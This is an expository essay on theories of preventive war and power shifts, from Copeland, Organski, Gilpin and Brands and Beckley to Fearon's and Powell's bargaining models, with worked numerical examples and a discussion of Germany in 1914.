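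Britain's restraint towards the United States is consistent with Copeland's theory. Britain was one of several great powers and had no commanding military lead over each of the others, so he would not expect it to start a major war. A better test would be a state that had such a lead, foresaw deep decline and had run out of milder remedies. Finding several such states that stayed at peace would seriously weaken the theory.

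### Dynamic realism

Copeland has since widened the theory. *Economic Interdependence and War* added leaders' expectations about future trade, and *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) develops the expanded theory into what he calls dynamic realism. A state that depends on foreign markets and raw materials may foresee decline because it expects to lose access to them, even while its economy is growing. This kind of decline is easier to prevent than one caused by a rival's larger population, because the rival can change its trade policy.

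Copeland presents dynamic realism as a merger of offensive and defensive realism. Offensive realists argue that even a state seeking only security may have to expand to protect itself against future threats, while defensive realists warn that expansion can create those threats. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, an opinion essay on his two later books, quotes Copeland on how states have to manage both dangers at once. His 2000 book had already described a version of this problem, in which a declining leader must choose between accepting a loss of power and risking an accidental war.

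The new theory divides the world economy into three realms in which a great power trades: its own sphere, neutral countries open to everyone, and its rival's sphere. Every great power tries to extend its reach beyond the first realm and eventually collides with another doing the same. Leaders also judge whether the rival is rational and whether it wants security or something else, such as glory. As Nathaniel Smith explains in his review for the Independent Institute, a leader who thinks the rival is becoming less rational or less interested in security will expect trade to get worse and will adopt harder policies, and the rival may respond in kind.

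This partly corrects the earlier theory's limited treatment of intentions. It also reintroduces ideology and domestic politics, though mainly as things one state observes about another. Fordham finds that one-sidedness puzzling in the 2015 book, where Copeland allowed that domestic politics might matter in the other state but gave it little weight in the state that started the conflict.

Copeland now accepts that no single theory explains every event. He distinguishes causes that propel a state towards conflict from those that merely facilitate, constrain, accelerate, reinforce or distort. For instance, he treats fear of British encroachment as the main cause of American expansion before 1848, and slavery and the ideology of manifest destiny as facilitating causes. These labels allow for a richer history, but they also make the theory harder to refute, because whenever ideology turns out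 to matter, Copeland can call it a facilitating cause and still treat trade as the main one.

In support of his trade argument, Copeland found that economic interdependence had a moderate or strong causal role in thirty of forty periods between 1790 and 1991. Fordham points out that the book never defines a great power. It also splits the Cold War into eleven periods while counting the Napoleonic Wars as one, so the totals depend partly on where Copeland chose to begin and end each period.

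Lieutenant Colonel Daniel McGuire, in a review of *A World Safe for Commerce* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds the classification of rivals too simple and notes that Copeland rarely uses it in the historical chapters. McGuire adds that the diagrams of the three realms assume a contest between two powers. This loses a useful part of *The Origins of Major War*, in which the number of great powers determined how strong a declining state had to be before it would attack.

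Copeland's analysis of China changed considerably between 2000 and 2024. In 2000 he saw the United States as far ahead in military, economic and potential power, and recommended continued engagement. He expected a harder choice in ten or twenty years if China kept growing quickly. American policy would then depend less on Chinese goodwill than on how deep and inevitable American leaders thought their country's decline was. By 2024 he was asking whether China's economy would overtake America's and what kind of state China would become. In his worst scenario, China has the larger economy and its government no longer seeks security rationally. In his earlier theory, China's growth alone could provoke a hard American line. His later theory, dynamic realism, gives both governments more influence over the outcome, because each can change what the other expects from trade.

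## Whether rising or declining states start the wars

Van Evera and Copeland both expect the declining state to have the stronger reason to attack. In power transition theory, the danger comes from the rising state instead. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who set out the theory in 1958, argued that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state and begins to overtake it.

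### The dissatisfied challenger

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it, and a larger number of middling and small states below them. The dominant state and its allies set the rules for trade, borders and diplomacy, and benefit most from them. States grow mainly by industrialising, which they do at different times, so a large country that industrialises late can overtake an older power without winning a war or finding an ally.

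In Organski's view, the pyramid is stable as long as the satisfied states are much stronger than the dissatisfied ones. When a dissatisfied state becomes roughly as strong as the leader, it has a reason to fight over the rules and a fair chance of winning. This contradicts the older belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. It could also explain why the United States, which was largely content with the order Britain had built, overtook Britain peacefully.

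Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared the strongest states in periods of about twenty years from 1860, using gross national product as the measure of power. They treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger one's output, and counted only the largest wars, such as the two world wars. Among the contenders for the leading position, they found no war in the four cases where one state was clearly stronger, and none in the six where they were equal but neither was overtaking the other. Five of the ten cases in which one state was overtaking the other led to war.

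On these figures, an overtaking appears necessary for a major war but far from sufficient. The evidence is thinner than it appears, because a war between alliances is counted once for each pair of opponents. The findings also depend on how power is measured, since Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama got significantly different results when they repeated the test in 1988 with a five-part measure. The association between overtaking and war also does not show which side attacked.

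### Why a rising state might not wait

*Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously* (Henripin, 2007) takes up Copeland's objection that a rising state should wait. It adds that only very short-sighted leaders would attack at parity if they expected their country to keep rising.

In a hypothetical example, a rising state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today and expects a 70 per cent chance in ten years. Its leaders value victory at 1, defeat at 0 and life under the existing rules at *s*. Out of a total weight of 1, they give *w* to everything that happens after the first ten years. War now is worth 0.5 to them, and waiting ten years before fighting is worth *s*(1 − *w*) + 0.7*w*.

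| Rising state | War now | War in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly content and patient (*s* = 0.4, *w* = 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Very dissatisfied (*s* = 0.1, *w* = 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Impatient (*s* = 0.4, *w* = 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Expects to be stopped, so that its later odds are only 30 per cent (*s* = 0.4, *w* = 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Dissatisfaction changes the decision only if it is severe. With the other values as in the first row, *s* has to fall below 0.2. Including the costs of fighting would make waiting more attractive, because waiting postpones them. In the last row, the state has been rising but now expects its odds to get worse, so its leaders reason as those of a declining state would.

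Organski's theory therefore depends heavily on dissatisfaction, yet Henripin complains that its supporters have never said clearly what dissatisfaction consists of. Some later researchers have used military build-ups as a sign of it. But a state may also arm out of fear, so researchers cannot tell from a build-up alone whether a challenger wants new rules or expects an attack.

In a 1992 article, Kim and Morrow used a mathematical model to work out when a rising state would be willing to fight. In the model, the state is more willing when its leaders like taking risks, are dissatisfied with existing arrangements, and expect small losses from war. It is less willing when power is shifting quickly, which fits the idea that a fast-growing state gains more by waiting.

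A simplified version of the argument about risk shows why equality of power might matter. Suppose a settlement would give the rising state a share of the disputed prize equal to its chance of winning a war, *p*. Its leaders like gambles, so they value a share *x* at *x*². The settlement is worth *p*² to them, while a war for the whole prize is worth *p* before costs. War's advantage before costs, *p* − *p*², is greatest when the odds are even. If fighting costs 0.2, these leaders prefer war when their chance of winning is between about 28 and 72 per cent. Outside that range, the outcome is too predictable for the gamble to be worth the cost.

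Kim and Morrow do not think war is especially likely at the moment a rising state overtakes its rival. A state that gains from making demands should make them throughout its rise, whether it has 70 or 130 per cent of its rival's strength. If the rival grants them along the way, grievances cannot keep building up to the point where the two are equal. In their view, large wars begin as small ones that other powers join, as when Austria's war on Serbia became the First World War, because no government would start a war that it expected to be long and bloody.

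Henripin notes that Kim and Morrow leave out the possibility that the dominant state attacks first. Their model can explain why some rising states fight, but it cannot show whether declining states start wars more often.

### When the leading state strikes first

Robert Gilpin's theory of hegemonic war similarly starts from an order run by its strongest state, the hegemon. As other states grow at different rates, the old distribution of territory, prestige and wealth matches their actual strength less and less. In Henripin's summary of Gilpin's 1981 book, the hegemon can respond by bringing its commitments back into line with its resources or by going to war to stop the challenger.

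Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces the idea to Thucydides. Sparta's power rested on farming and a land army. Sea trade, naval forces and city walls then became more important, and Athens was better placed to use them. Sparta did not adapt, partly because its leaders feared a revolt by the enslaved helots who worked its land. Once the Spartans believed that their position would worsen with time, the only decision left was when to fight. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then. Gilpin thinks this hardly matters, because the Spartans believed it was still growing.

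Gilpin doesn't claim to know which side will attack. Historians still disagree about who began the Peloponnesian War, because an Athenian decree against the city of Megara can be seen either as the cause or as a move in a war that Sparta's side had already started. Gilpin compares his theory to the theory of evolution because it helps explain the past but cannot predict who will start a hegemonic war or when. His modern examples are the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. He chose them because they transformed the international order, so they illustrate his argument without testing it.

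### Challengers whose rise is ending

Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, agree that a steadily rising state should bide its time. They think the most dangerous state is a challenger whose prospects worsen after years of fast growth, either because its economy slows or because its own behavior has united its rivals against it. Growth has given it a strong army and large ambitions, and the expected decline gives it a reason to hurry. Japan's economy grew by 6.1 per cent a year from 1904 to 1919 but only 1.8 per cent in the 1920s, before the country expanded in China and attacked the United States. Germany in 1914 had passed Britain in industry but was surrounded by a hostile alliance and losing ground to Russia.

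This argument is less opposed to Copeland's than it first appears. Germany is a main example for both, and scholars can call it rising if they compare it with Britain or declining if they compare it with Russia. An interview in Tufts Now (2026) defines a rising power as one growing much faster than the world average, but such a state can still be falling behind a particular neighbour.

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley defines a "peaking power" as a great power whose economy grew by at least 3.5 per cent a year for a decade or more, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen in the past 150 years and concluded that none quietly accepted slower growth.

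Because the rule selects states by their growth, it does not exclude those that stayed at peace. But Beckley defines expansion very broadly, counting both Japan's conquests in the 1930s and its surge of foreign investment and naval patrols after its postwar boom ended in the 1970s. In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) explains the difference between such cases by access to foreign markets and type of government, with autocracies that face closed markets the most likely to use force. His cases are better evidence that slowing powers look for gains abroad than that they start great-power wars. Fast-growing powers expand too, so comparing his cases with states whose growth continued would show the effect of a slowdown more clearly. Brands and Beckley's account of Germany in 1914 also relies mainly on its encirclement, which the growth rule does not measure.

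Charles Doran's older power cycle theory explains why the end of a rise may take leaders by surprise. In *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, Doran follows each state's share of the total power in the system. If there are only two states and one grows faster by *d* a year, its share *s* increases by roughly *d* × *s*(1 − *s*) a year. With a growth advantage of four percentage points, it gains about one point of share a year when it has half the total, but less than 0.4 points when it has 90 per cent. Its rise slows even though its growth rate has not changed, so leaders who projected the earlier trend will have expected too much. Doran thinks war is more likely after such a reversal of expectations. Henripin doubts that leaders think in these terms, since they usually compare themselves with one or two rivals rather than with the whole system.

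Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether China is still rising or has peaked relative to the United States. As evidence of a peak, Brands and Beckley cited a shrinking workforce and a fall in China's official growth rate from 14 per cent in 2007 to 6 per cent in 2019. A review of their book *Danger Zone* in Responsible Statecraft (2022) objected that its forecast of a decade as dangerous as the years before 1914 and 1941 rested on historical analogy. According to China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, Chinese leaders reject the idea that their best days are over and think their path to greater influence is widening. If they sincerely believe this, they see no closing window to act on, even if Brands and Beckley are right about the economy.

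### Counting the cases

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, tested his theory of military strategy on twelve power shifts between 1860 and 1945. He chose pairs of great powers in which the weaker state's output changed by at least 20 per cent relative to the stronger one's over about a decade, and in which the declining state's planners saw the rising state as their main enemy in the region. Ten of the twelve pairs went to war. Lee codes the declining state as the attacker in six of these wars and the rising state as the attacker in four.

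Lee gave a theory credit for a case only if it correctly predicted both whether war would occur and who would start it. Power transition theory was right in two of the twelve cases, the theory that easy conquest causes war in three, and Copeland's dynamic differentials theory in four. Lee's own theory was right in seven, compared with about three for random guessing. All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy attacked, but only two of the seven with an attrition strategy stayed at peace. A plan for a quick victory therefore looks like a serious warning sign, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that peace will last.

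A state might adopt such a plan because it already wants to attack. Lee replies that nearly every army would like one, but only those with good intelligence and skilled planners can produce one. He also thinks decline puts the plan at risk, because a growing rival can use its extra troops to fill the gaps the attacker hoped to exploit.

The ten pairs that fought come from only four wars, counting each world war once. All four attacks by rising states are German attacks on France and Britain in the two world wars. Lee lists Germany in 1914 as rising relative to those two countries and declining relative to Russia, so what was largely one decision counts as evidence for both sides. If fear of Russia drove Germany in both wars, as Copeland believes, none of the four attacks is good evidence that rising states attack because they are rising.

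Lee avoided a common fault by choosing power shifts rather than wars as his cases, which let him include shifts that passed peacefully. But he stopped at 1945 because nuclear weapons might have changed the problem. His study therefore omits two large shifts between the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which ended in a war between them.

The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), from Graham Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases over five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and both ruling and rising powers attacked first. France, the ruling power, moved first against the Habsburgs in the 1520s. A century later Sweden, the rising power, attacked the Habsburgs because its king thought they meant to contain it. Spain and Portugal avoided war in 1494 by dividing the new lands between them,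 after mediation by the pope that was backed by the threat of excommunication.

Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases does not imply a 75 per cent chance of war, because his team had to judge which rivalries were serious enough to include, and rivals that fought are easier to notice than those that stayed quiet. Some cases are also very long. The Ottoman and Habsburg empires fought on and off from 1526 to 1699, and many neighbouring powers would have fought at least once in that time whatever happened to the balance between them. The list has no matching set of rivals whose relative power was steady, so it cannot show how much a power shift adds to the danger. The Belfer Center invites suggestions for further cases and has published replies to seven common criticisms.

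Large statistical studies avoid hand-picked cases but include many less relevant ones. Douglas Lemke, who works in the power transition tradition, found that the motive for preventive war was not strongly associated with war across 68,853 "dyad years" (one pair of states in one year). Henripin objects that the test mixes contests between a leading state and its challenger with every other pair in the data. A strong effect among a few great powers could disappear in a sample that size.

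All of these tests depend on how researchers measure power. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that gross domestic product and military spending exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries because they do not subtract what a state spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. With a measure that subtracts those costs, a rising state might overtake its rival much later or not at all. Kim and Morrow found that measures of power must also include allies' support, since a declining state can delay the moment of equality by finding new partners. Levy points out that German generals in 1914 expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared a war against Russia and France together after 1917.

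A single index also hides which kind of strength frightens a government. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army and Britain about German bombers, so Levy recommends testing military, economic and demographic measures separately. Even separate measures would miss the sudden jumps that Levy warns about, such as Russia's planned railway improvements before 1914 or Iraq's nuclear programme. Athens's new walls cancelled much of Sparta's military advantage, but they would not have shown up in a count of soldiers, people or wealth.

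## Why rivals fail to strike a bargain when power is shifting

A war usually leaves both sides worse off than if they had agreed beforehand to the terms it eventually produced. Leaders who know this should therefore look for a settlement that avoids war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any theory of war between rational states has to explain why they cannot find such a settlement or cannot keep to it. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, widely used textbooks have now replaced the older view, in which states simply seek victory, with this view of war as a failure of bargaining.

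Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two states dividing $100. Either can fight for all of it with an even chance of winning, but a war costs each of them $20. War is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war costs states A and B *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. The width of this bargaining range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

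Rivals can strike a bargain even when their odds of winning a war are uneven. A weaker state should get a smaller share, and a declining state's share should shrink as it loses strength. Fearon complains that most arguments about preventive war ignore the possibility of such bargains, and names Van Evera's doctoral thesis as the most developed exception.

One reason bargaining fails is private information. If both states in the example are certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe what the other says. Power shifts can make the problem worse. Fearon suggests that a rising state may fight to prove that it is stronger than others realise, and a declining state to prove that it is less weak than it looks.

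Wars caused by uncertainty about an opponent should not happen between states that know the truth about each other. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), doubts that this account fits the approach to the Second World War. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made larger and larger concessions to find out whether they would satisfy him. War became more likely as British leaders learned more, because they concluded that they were dealing with someone they would rather fight than satisfy.

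### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

The other main reason is the commitment problem. The declining state gives little weight to the rising state's promise of generous terms, because it knows it will have to accept worse ones once it is likely to do badly in a war. If the rising state cannot hand over enough immediately, the declining state does better by fighting now.

Copeland and many other realists trace the fear of decline to uncertainty about what a rival will want later. In Fearon's argument, a declining state can have this fear even when the two states understand each other perfectly and neither is greedy. It fears having to accept peace on bad terms later, whether or not it expects an attack. It could escape the problem if it could credibly threaten to fight later instead of giving in, but it cannot, because both sides know that giving in will be the better choice by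 then.

Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. A stronger Russian army would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans, which Austrian and German leaders feared would destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in return for safety from attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not conclude that this problem alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of Russian growth made them readier to risk being wrong. Patell and Guest see a similar problem with promises by a country with a commanding lead in AI, since penalties that seem large today might later seem trivial to it.

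Powell worked out a general condition for this kind of failure in 2004 and applied it to war in 2006. Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a territory. They value each period at δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). Let *D*(*t*) and *R*(*t*) be what the declining and rising states, respectively, can expect to secure by fighting at time *t*.

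The rising state can hand over everything in the current period. From the next period on, it will refuse any deal worth less to it than *R*(*t* + 1), because it could get that much by fighting. The best peace it can credibly offer is therefore worth 1 + δ[*B* − *R*(*t* + 1)]. Since 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, this simplifies to *B* − δ*R*(*t* + 1), and the declining state fights when

*D*(*t*) + δ*R*(*t* + 1) > *B*.

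In words, bargaining fails when the declining state's value for war now and the rising state's value for war one period later add up to more than there is to divide. Powell writes the same condition as

δ*R*(*t* + 1) − *R*(*t*) > *B* − [*R*(*t*) + *D*(*t*)].

The left side of the condition is the size of the power shift over one period, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. The condition therefore holds only if the shift is both large and fast.

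### A numerical example

A simpler version of Fearon's model shows how much the speed of a shift can matter. The declining state would win a war fought now with probability *p*, and a war fought next year or later with probability *p* − *d*. Its losses from fighting equal a share *c* of the value of the whole prize, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The rising state makes all the offers.

War now is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. Next year the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, so the declining state's future from then on will be worth (*p* − *d* − *c*)/(1 − δ). The most it can get by accepting peace is all of this year's benefits plus that future, discounted by one year. It fights if

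(*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(*p* − *d* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives δ*d* > (1 − δ)(1 + *c* − *p*), or

*d* > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 + *c* − *p*).

With δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.044. War follows if the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 70 to 40 per cent within a year. For that state, fighting now is worth six years of full benefits, while the future after the fall is worth 2.7 years. To keep the peace, the rising state would have to hand over 3.3 years' worth of benefits in a single year.

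If the same fall takes ten years, at three percentage points a year, the two states can avoid war. The rising state has to give up 87 per cent of the benefits in the first year and 60 per cent in the tenth. After that, the declining state accepts 30 per cent a year. Each year's fall is below the threshold, but it comes closest in the first year because the threshold rises as *p* gets smaller.

The calculation assumes that both governments know the odds and how quickly they will change, that they care only about average results, and that the shift will happen unless there is a war. It also assumes that the rising state cannot borrow against its future to pay its rival now, and that war would still be worth something to the declining state after the fall. If war is costly enough, no fall can make it worthwhile. With these values for δ and *p*, that happens once war costs the declining state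 60 per cent of the prize, because a single year's benefits are then worth at least as much as fighting. Secure nuclear forces could make war that costly.

The threshold is low partly because the rising state makes every offer and so keeps everything the two states save by avoiding later wars. Powell's general condition allows the declining state to receive those savings instead. If the rising state would also lose a tenth of the prize by fighting, his condition requires a fall of more than about 0.244 in one year, so the fall of 0.30 still causes war. For falls between 0.044 and 0.244, the outcome depends on how well the declining state can bargain once it is weaker.

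### Slow declines

Colin Krainin has shown that slow but persistent power shifts can also cause preventive war. This does not contradict the ten-year example, because the two results rest on different assumptions about how much leaders value the distant future.

Powell's condition compares one period with the next. The rising state, however, can wait until it has finished growing before it fights or threatens to, so the declining state has to consider the whole decline. Peace is impossible if, for any number of years *k*,

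*D*(*t*) + δ<sup>*k*</sup>*R*(*t* + *k*) > *B*.

Suppose again that war costs each side a tenth of the prize. With δ at 0.9, war now is worth 6 to the declining state. The rising state's value for war grows from 2 to 5 over the ten years, but after discounting it is never worth more than about 2.1 today. Together, the two sides' values stay well below the 10 there is to divide. With δ at 0.99, there is 100 to divide. War now is worth 60 to the declining state, and war in ten years is worth about 45 today to the rising state. No settlement can give both of them that much, although none of the ten yearly steps meets Powell's condition.

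The table shows the declining state's first-year choice when the rising state makes the offers. Values are in years of the full benefits.

| Weight on the next year (δ) | Chance of winning, now and next year | War now | Best peaceful offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70%, then 40% | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.90 | 70%, then 67% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 | 70%, then 67% | 60.0 | 57.4 |

When δ is 0.9, the next ten years account for about 65 per cent of the value leaders place on the future, so concessions during those years can make up for a worse position later. When δ is 0.99, the same ten years account for less than 10 per cent. Patience therefore makes war more likely here, although it usually helps rivals cooperate. Elected leaders who can leave the consequences of decline to a successor may behave as if δ were low, which would make slow shifts less dangerous.

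Most of the decade-long shifts in output in Lee's historical cases ended in war, which is a reason to take slow shifts seriously. But the chance of victory can change faster than output, so his cases do not show whether Krainin's mechanism operated in them.

### When a concession or a delay shifts power

A large first-strike advantage can create a commitment problem, just as economic growth can. A state that keeps talking instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Powell argues that when the advantage of striking first is large, this decision itself causes a sudden shift in power. Commitment problems can therefore cause bargaining to break down before both preemptive and preventive wars, even though the motives for these wars differ.

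Suppose a state would win with probability *f* if it attacked first and *s* if its rival did. Fearon shows that no settlement will keep both states from attacking if *f* − *s* is greater than their combined costs of war. He doubts that this often causes a war by itself. The European powers had lived in peace with the same military technology until July 1914, although many of their leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking. Fearon thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other disputes harder to settle.

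States also bargain over things that make them stronger, such as border territory. Van Evera blames Soviet haste for the attack on Finland in 1939. Fearon points instead to the commitment problem, arguing that the Finns feared Stalin would use the small islands he demanded to press them for more. The two explanations are compatible, but if Fearon is right, extra time would have helped less, because Stalin still could not have credibly promised to make no further demands.

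Fearon later found that such bargaining need not end in war if the states can trade territory in small pieces, each of which changes the balance only slightly. A concession that shifts the balance sharply is more dangerous. Powell calculates how large the shift must be to make war certain if fighting destroys a fixed share of what the states are dividing. If that share is a fifth, giving up a mountain pass would have to raise the other side's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points, which few passes would do.

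### Build-ups that a rival can and cannot see

In the growth examples, power shifts regardless of what the rising state does. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts that governments choose to make. As Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, economic growth seldom produces a large and rapid shift. Most such shifts come from military investments.

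Debs and Monteiro argue that there will be no war if a rival can see the investment. A build-up large enough to change the balance would provoke an attack, so the state considering one decides against it. Suppose that a weapons programme would cause the fall from 70 to 40 per cent in the numerical example. If the declining state sees the programme begin, it attacks, and the resulting war is worth only two years of benefits to the state that started the programme, compared with four if it had left the balance alone.

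Secrecy changes this choice because the rising state can expect benefits worth about 6.7 years if it finishes the programme unnoticed. It has reason to try whenever the chance of discovery is below about 57 per cent. The declining state knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. In the example, it will attack once it puts the chance of a hidden programme above about 15 per cent, even if it is offered all of this year's benefits. A government that attacks at 20 per cent is acting rationally by these figures, but it will find no programme four times out of five. Such a war may turn out to be mistaken, as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 did.

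A state with no weapons programme would like to prove that it has none, but inspectors who visit one site learn little about the others. Even when a build-up is visible, a rival can deter it only if it is able to attack before the build-up is complete and is willing to accept the consequences. Britain and France knew enough about German rearmament in the mid-1930s to worry about it, but they did not attack.

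### Bargaining over the shift itself

Fearon noticed that a rising state might avoid an attack by giving up some of its future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) developed this idea into a model in which two states divide both territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. War never occurs in this model, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise have been, because the rising state can always give up enough future strength to make its promises believable. In the numerical example, the rising state could limit its growth so that its rival's chance of winning fell by no more than 4.4 percentage points in the first year. Peace on those terms would be worth four years of benefits to the rising state, compared with two for war.

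States have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Russian victories over Turkey from 1769 alarmed Austria, and the two states, together with Prussia, eventually restored the balance by taking land from Poland. After the Second World War, France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that German growth would not again become a military threat.

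The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 went further by requiring states to destroy ships they already had or were building. Chadefaux argues that naval rivalry between Britain and the United States was tenser than people now remember, but it is hard to know whether the two countries would have fought without the treaty. Japan, another signatory, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. The treaty is better evidence that rising states will sometimes accept limits than that the limits prevented a war.

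Chadefaux adds that many bargains leave no record, because a state may hold back its growth or its conquests when it expects others to object. This is plausible and fits Debs and Monteiro's argument about visible build-ups, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher who finds no negotiation cannot tell whether the states failed to bargain or had no need to.

Bargaining over power can fail because some capabilities cannot be transferred and others are hard to divide. A state cannot hand over its soldiers' experience or its engineers' knowledge, though Chadefaux thinks it can often compensate by giving up ships or land. A country either has a first nuclear weapon or does not, so the concession available may be too small to reassure its rival or so large that it exposes the country to a new danger.

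A more serious difficulty is that many sources of strength are valuable in themselves. A state can destroy warships without taking away much that its citizens enjoy, but slowing its economy makes them poorer. Chadefaux suggests that China might be unwilling to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. He also shows that a deal can fail when the same territory or wealth provides both benefits and power, and one state is more patient than the other. A declining state that cares a great deal about the future will demand large concessions now. A rising state that cares mainly about the present will find them too large, even though it will be able to recover its losses later.

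Chadefaux supposes that autocratic leaders may be more patient than elected ones, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. He acknowledges that the idea is hard to test because nobody can observe how much a government values the future.

An agreement to limit power also has to last. Chadefaux's model has only two periods, so a rising state that accepts a limit has no later period in which to abandon it. Real states can start building again. An agreement protects the declining state much better if rebuilding takes years and is easy to see, because that state can then respond before the balance changes.

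### What the models leave out

These models usually treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that bargaining can fail when a ruling faction decides for the state instead. Suppose that the faction keeps 90 per cent of the country's resources while in power and gets 10 per cent if it loses power. It has a 30 per cent chance of keeping power after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. The country has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize, and defeat would leave the faction with nothing. War is worth about 0.52 of the prize's original value to the faction, while a settlement that gave the country the entire prize would be worth only 0.34. No foreign concession over the prize can persuade the faction to accept peace, because it wants security from its opponents at home, who cannot credibly promise to share power later.

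Most of the models also include only two states. Chadefaux argues that third parties can make a bargain over power riskier, because a rising state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may become vulnerable to another. This complicates the view, shared by Copeland and Levy, that a system with several great powers is safer than one with two.

Powell points out that most of the models omit another cost, the expense of keeping the peace. A state may be able to deter its rival forever and still prefer a war that would let it stop paying for deterrence. Eisenhower had this expense in mind when he wondered in 1953 about starting a war. He thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack but feared that the permanent cost would lead to war or dictatorship. This motive for war can exist without a power shift, so stopping a rival's growth would not remove it.

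In the models, a real power shift can make every bargain fail, but leaders act on the shift they expect. In the ten-year example, a declining state that wrongly expected its chance of winning to fall to 40 per cent within a year would value peace at 3.7 instead of 6.1, and would start a war it had no reason to fight. The rising state would know the estimate was wrong, but the declining state would have no reason to believe its reassurance, because the rising state would offer the same reassurance if the estimate were right.

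Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon accepts that anarchy and private information are always present, but replies that a specific model can still identify what varies, such as the size of a power shift or the cost of fighting. To apply these models to a real crisis, a researcher would have to estimate the odds of victory, how fast they were changing and how much each government cared about the future.

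Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that leaders make such estimates carefully. A rational leader who thinks a rival may have hidden strengths should become less confident of victory when the rival refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although leaders often revised their views of how willing a rival was to fight.

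## What great powers in decline have done

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war while their leaders said time was running out. Britain also saw the United States gaining on it around 1900 and Germany doing so in the 1930s, but it did not attack either country to stop its rise.

### Germany in 1914

Military defeat and revolution left Russia very weak in 1905, but it recovered quickly. *Decline or Renewal?* (Zelikow, 2019) describes how it stepped back from East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. In 1912 it began a military expansion that would peak in 1917. In *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (Good Authority, 2014), the political scientist Jack Snyder puts the expected increase in Russian military power at 40 per cent over three years. Russia was also modernising its railways, and faster trains threatened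 Germany's plan to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise.

On 7 July 1914, just after Germany had promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg discussed the situation with a young aide, Kurt Riezler. Riezler's diary, which Zelikow quotes, records that Russian military power was growing rapidly, that Austria was getting weaker, and that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its build-up in Poland. Many soldiers agreed. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* summarises their argument that Germany would soon have no real chance of winning a war against its neighbours. Some of them wanted war for its own sake.

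Copeland's theory fits this evidence well, because Germany had the strongest army in Europe and expected a decline it could not reverse. Power transition theory is also consistent with the case, since Germany had overtaken Britain, but it does not explain why German leaders worried so much about Russia.

Historians still disagree about whether those leaders chose war or only accepted the risk of it. Fritz Fischer held Germany primarily responsible and traced its policy to domestic instability and the belief that time was against it. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war even to punishing Serbia successfully in a local conflict, because 1914 might be its last good opportunity. Zelikow thinks Bethmann was not planning a preventive war in early July and was trying, without much thought, to support an ally.

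The historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany had a preventive motive. But in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, he argues that Fischer overstated what many of the documents show and played down how far Germany was reacting to Russian moves. Germany showed little interest in a compromise until the end of the crisis, which many historians treat as a sign that it wanted war. Trachtenberg answers that a government hoping for a good settlement also has reason to hold out, because the danger of war makes the other side give way.

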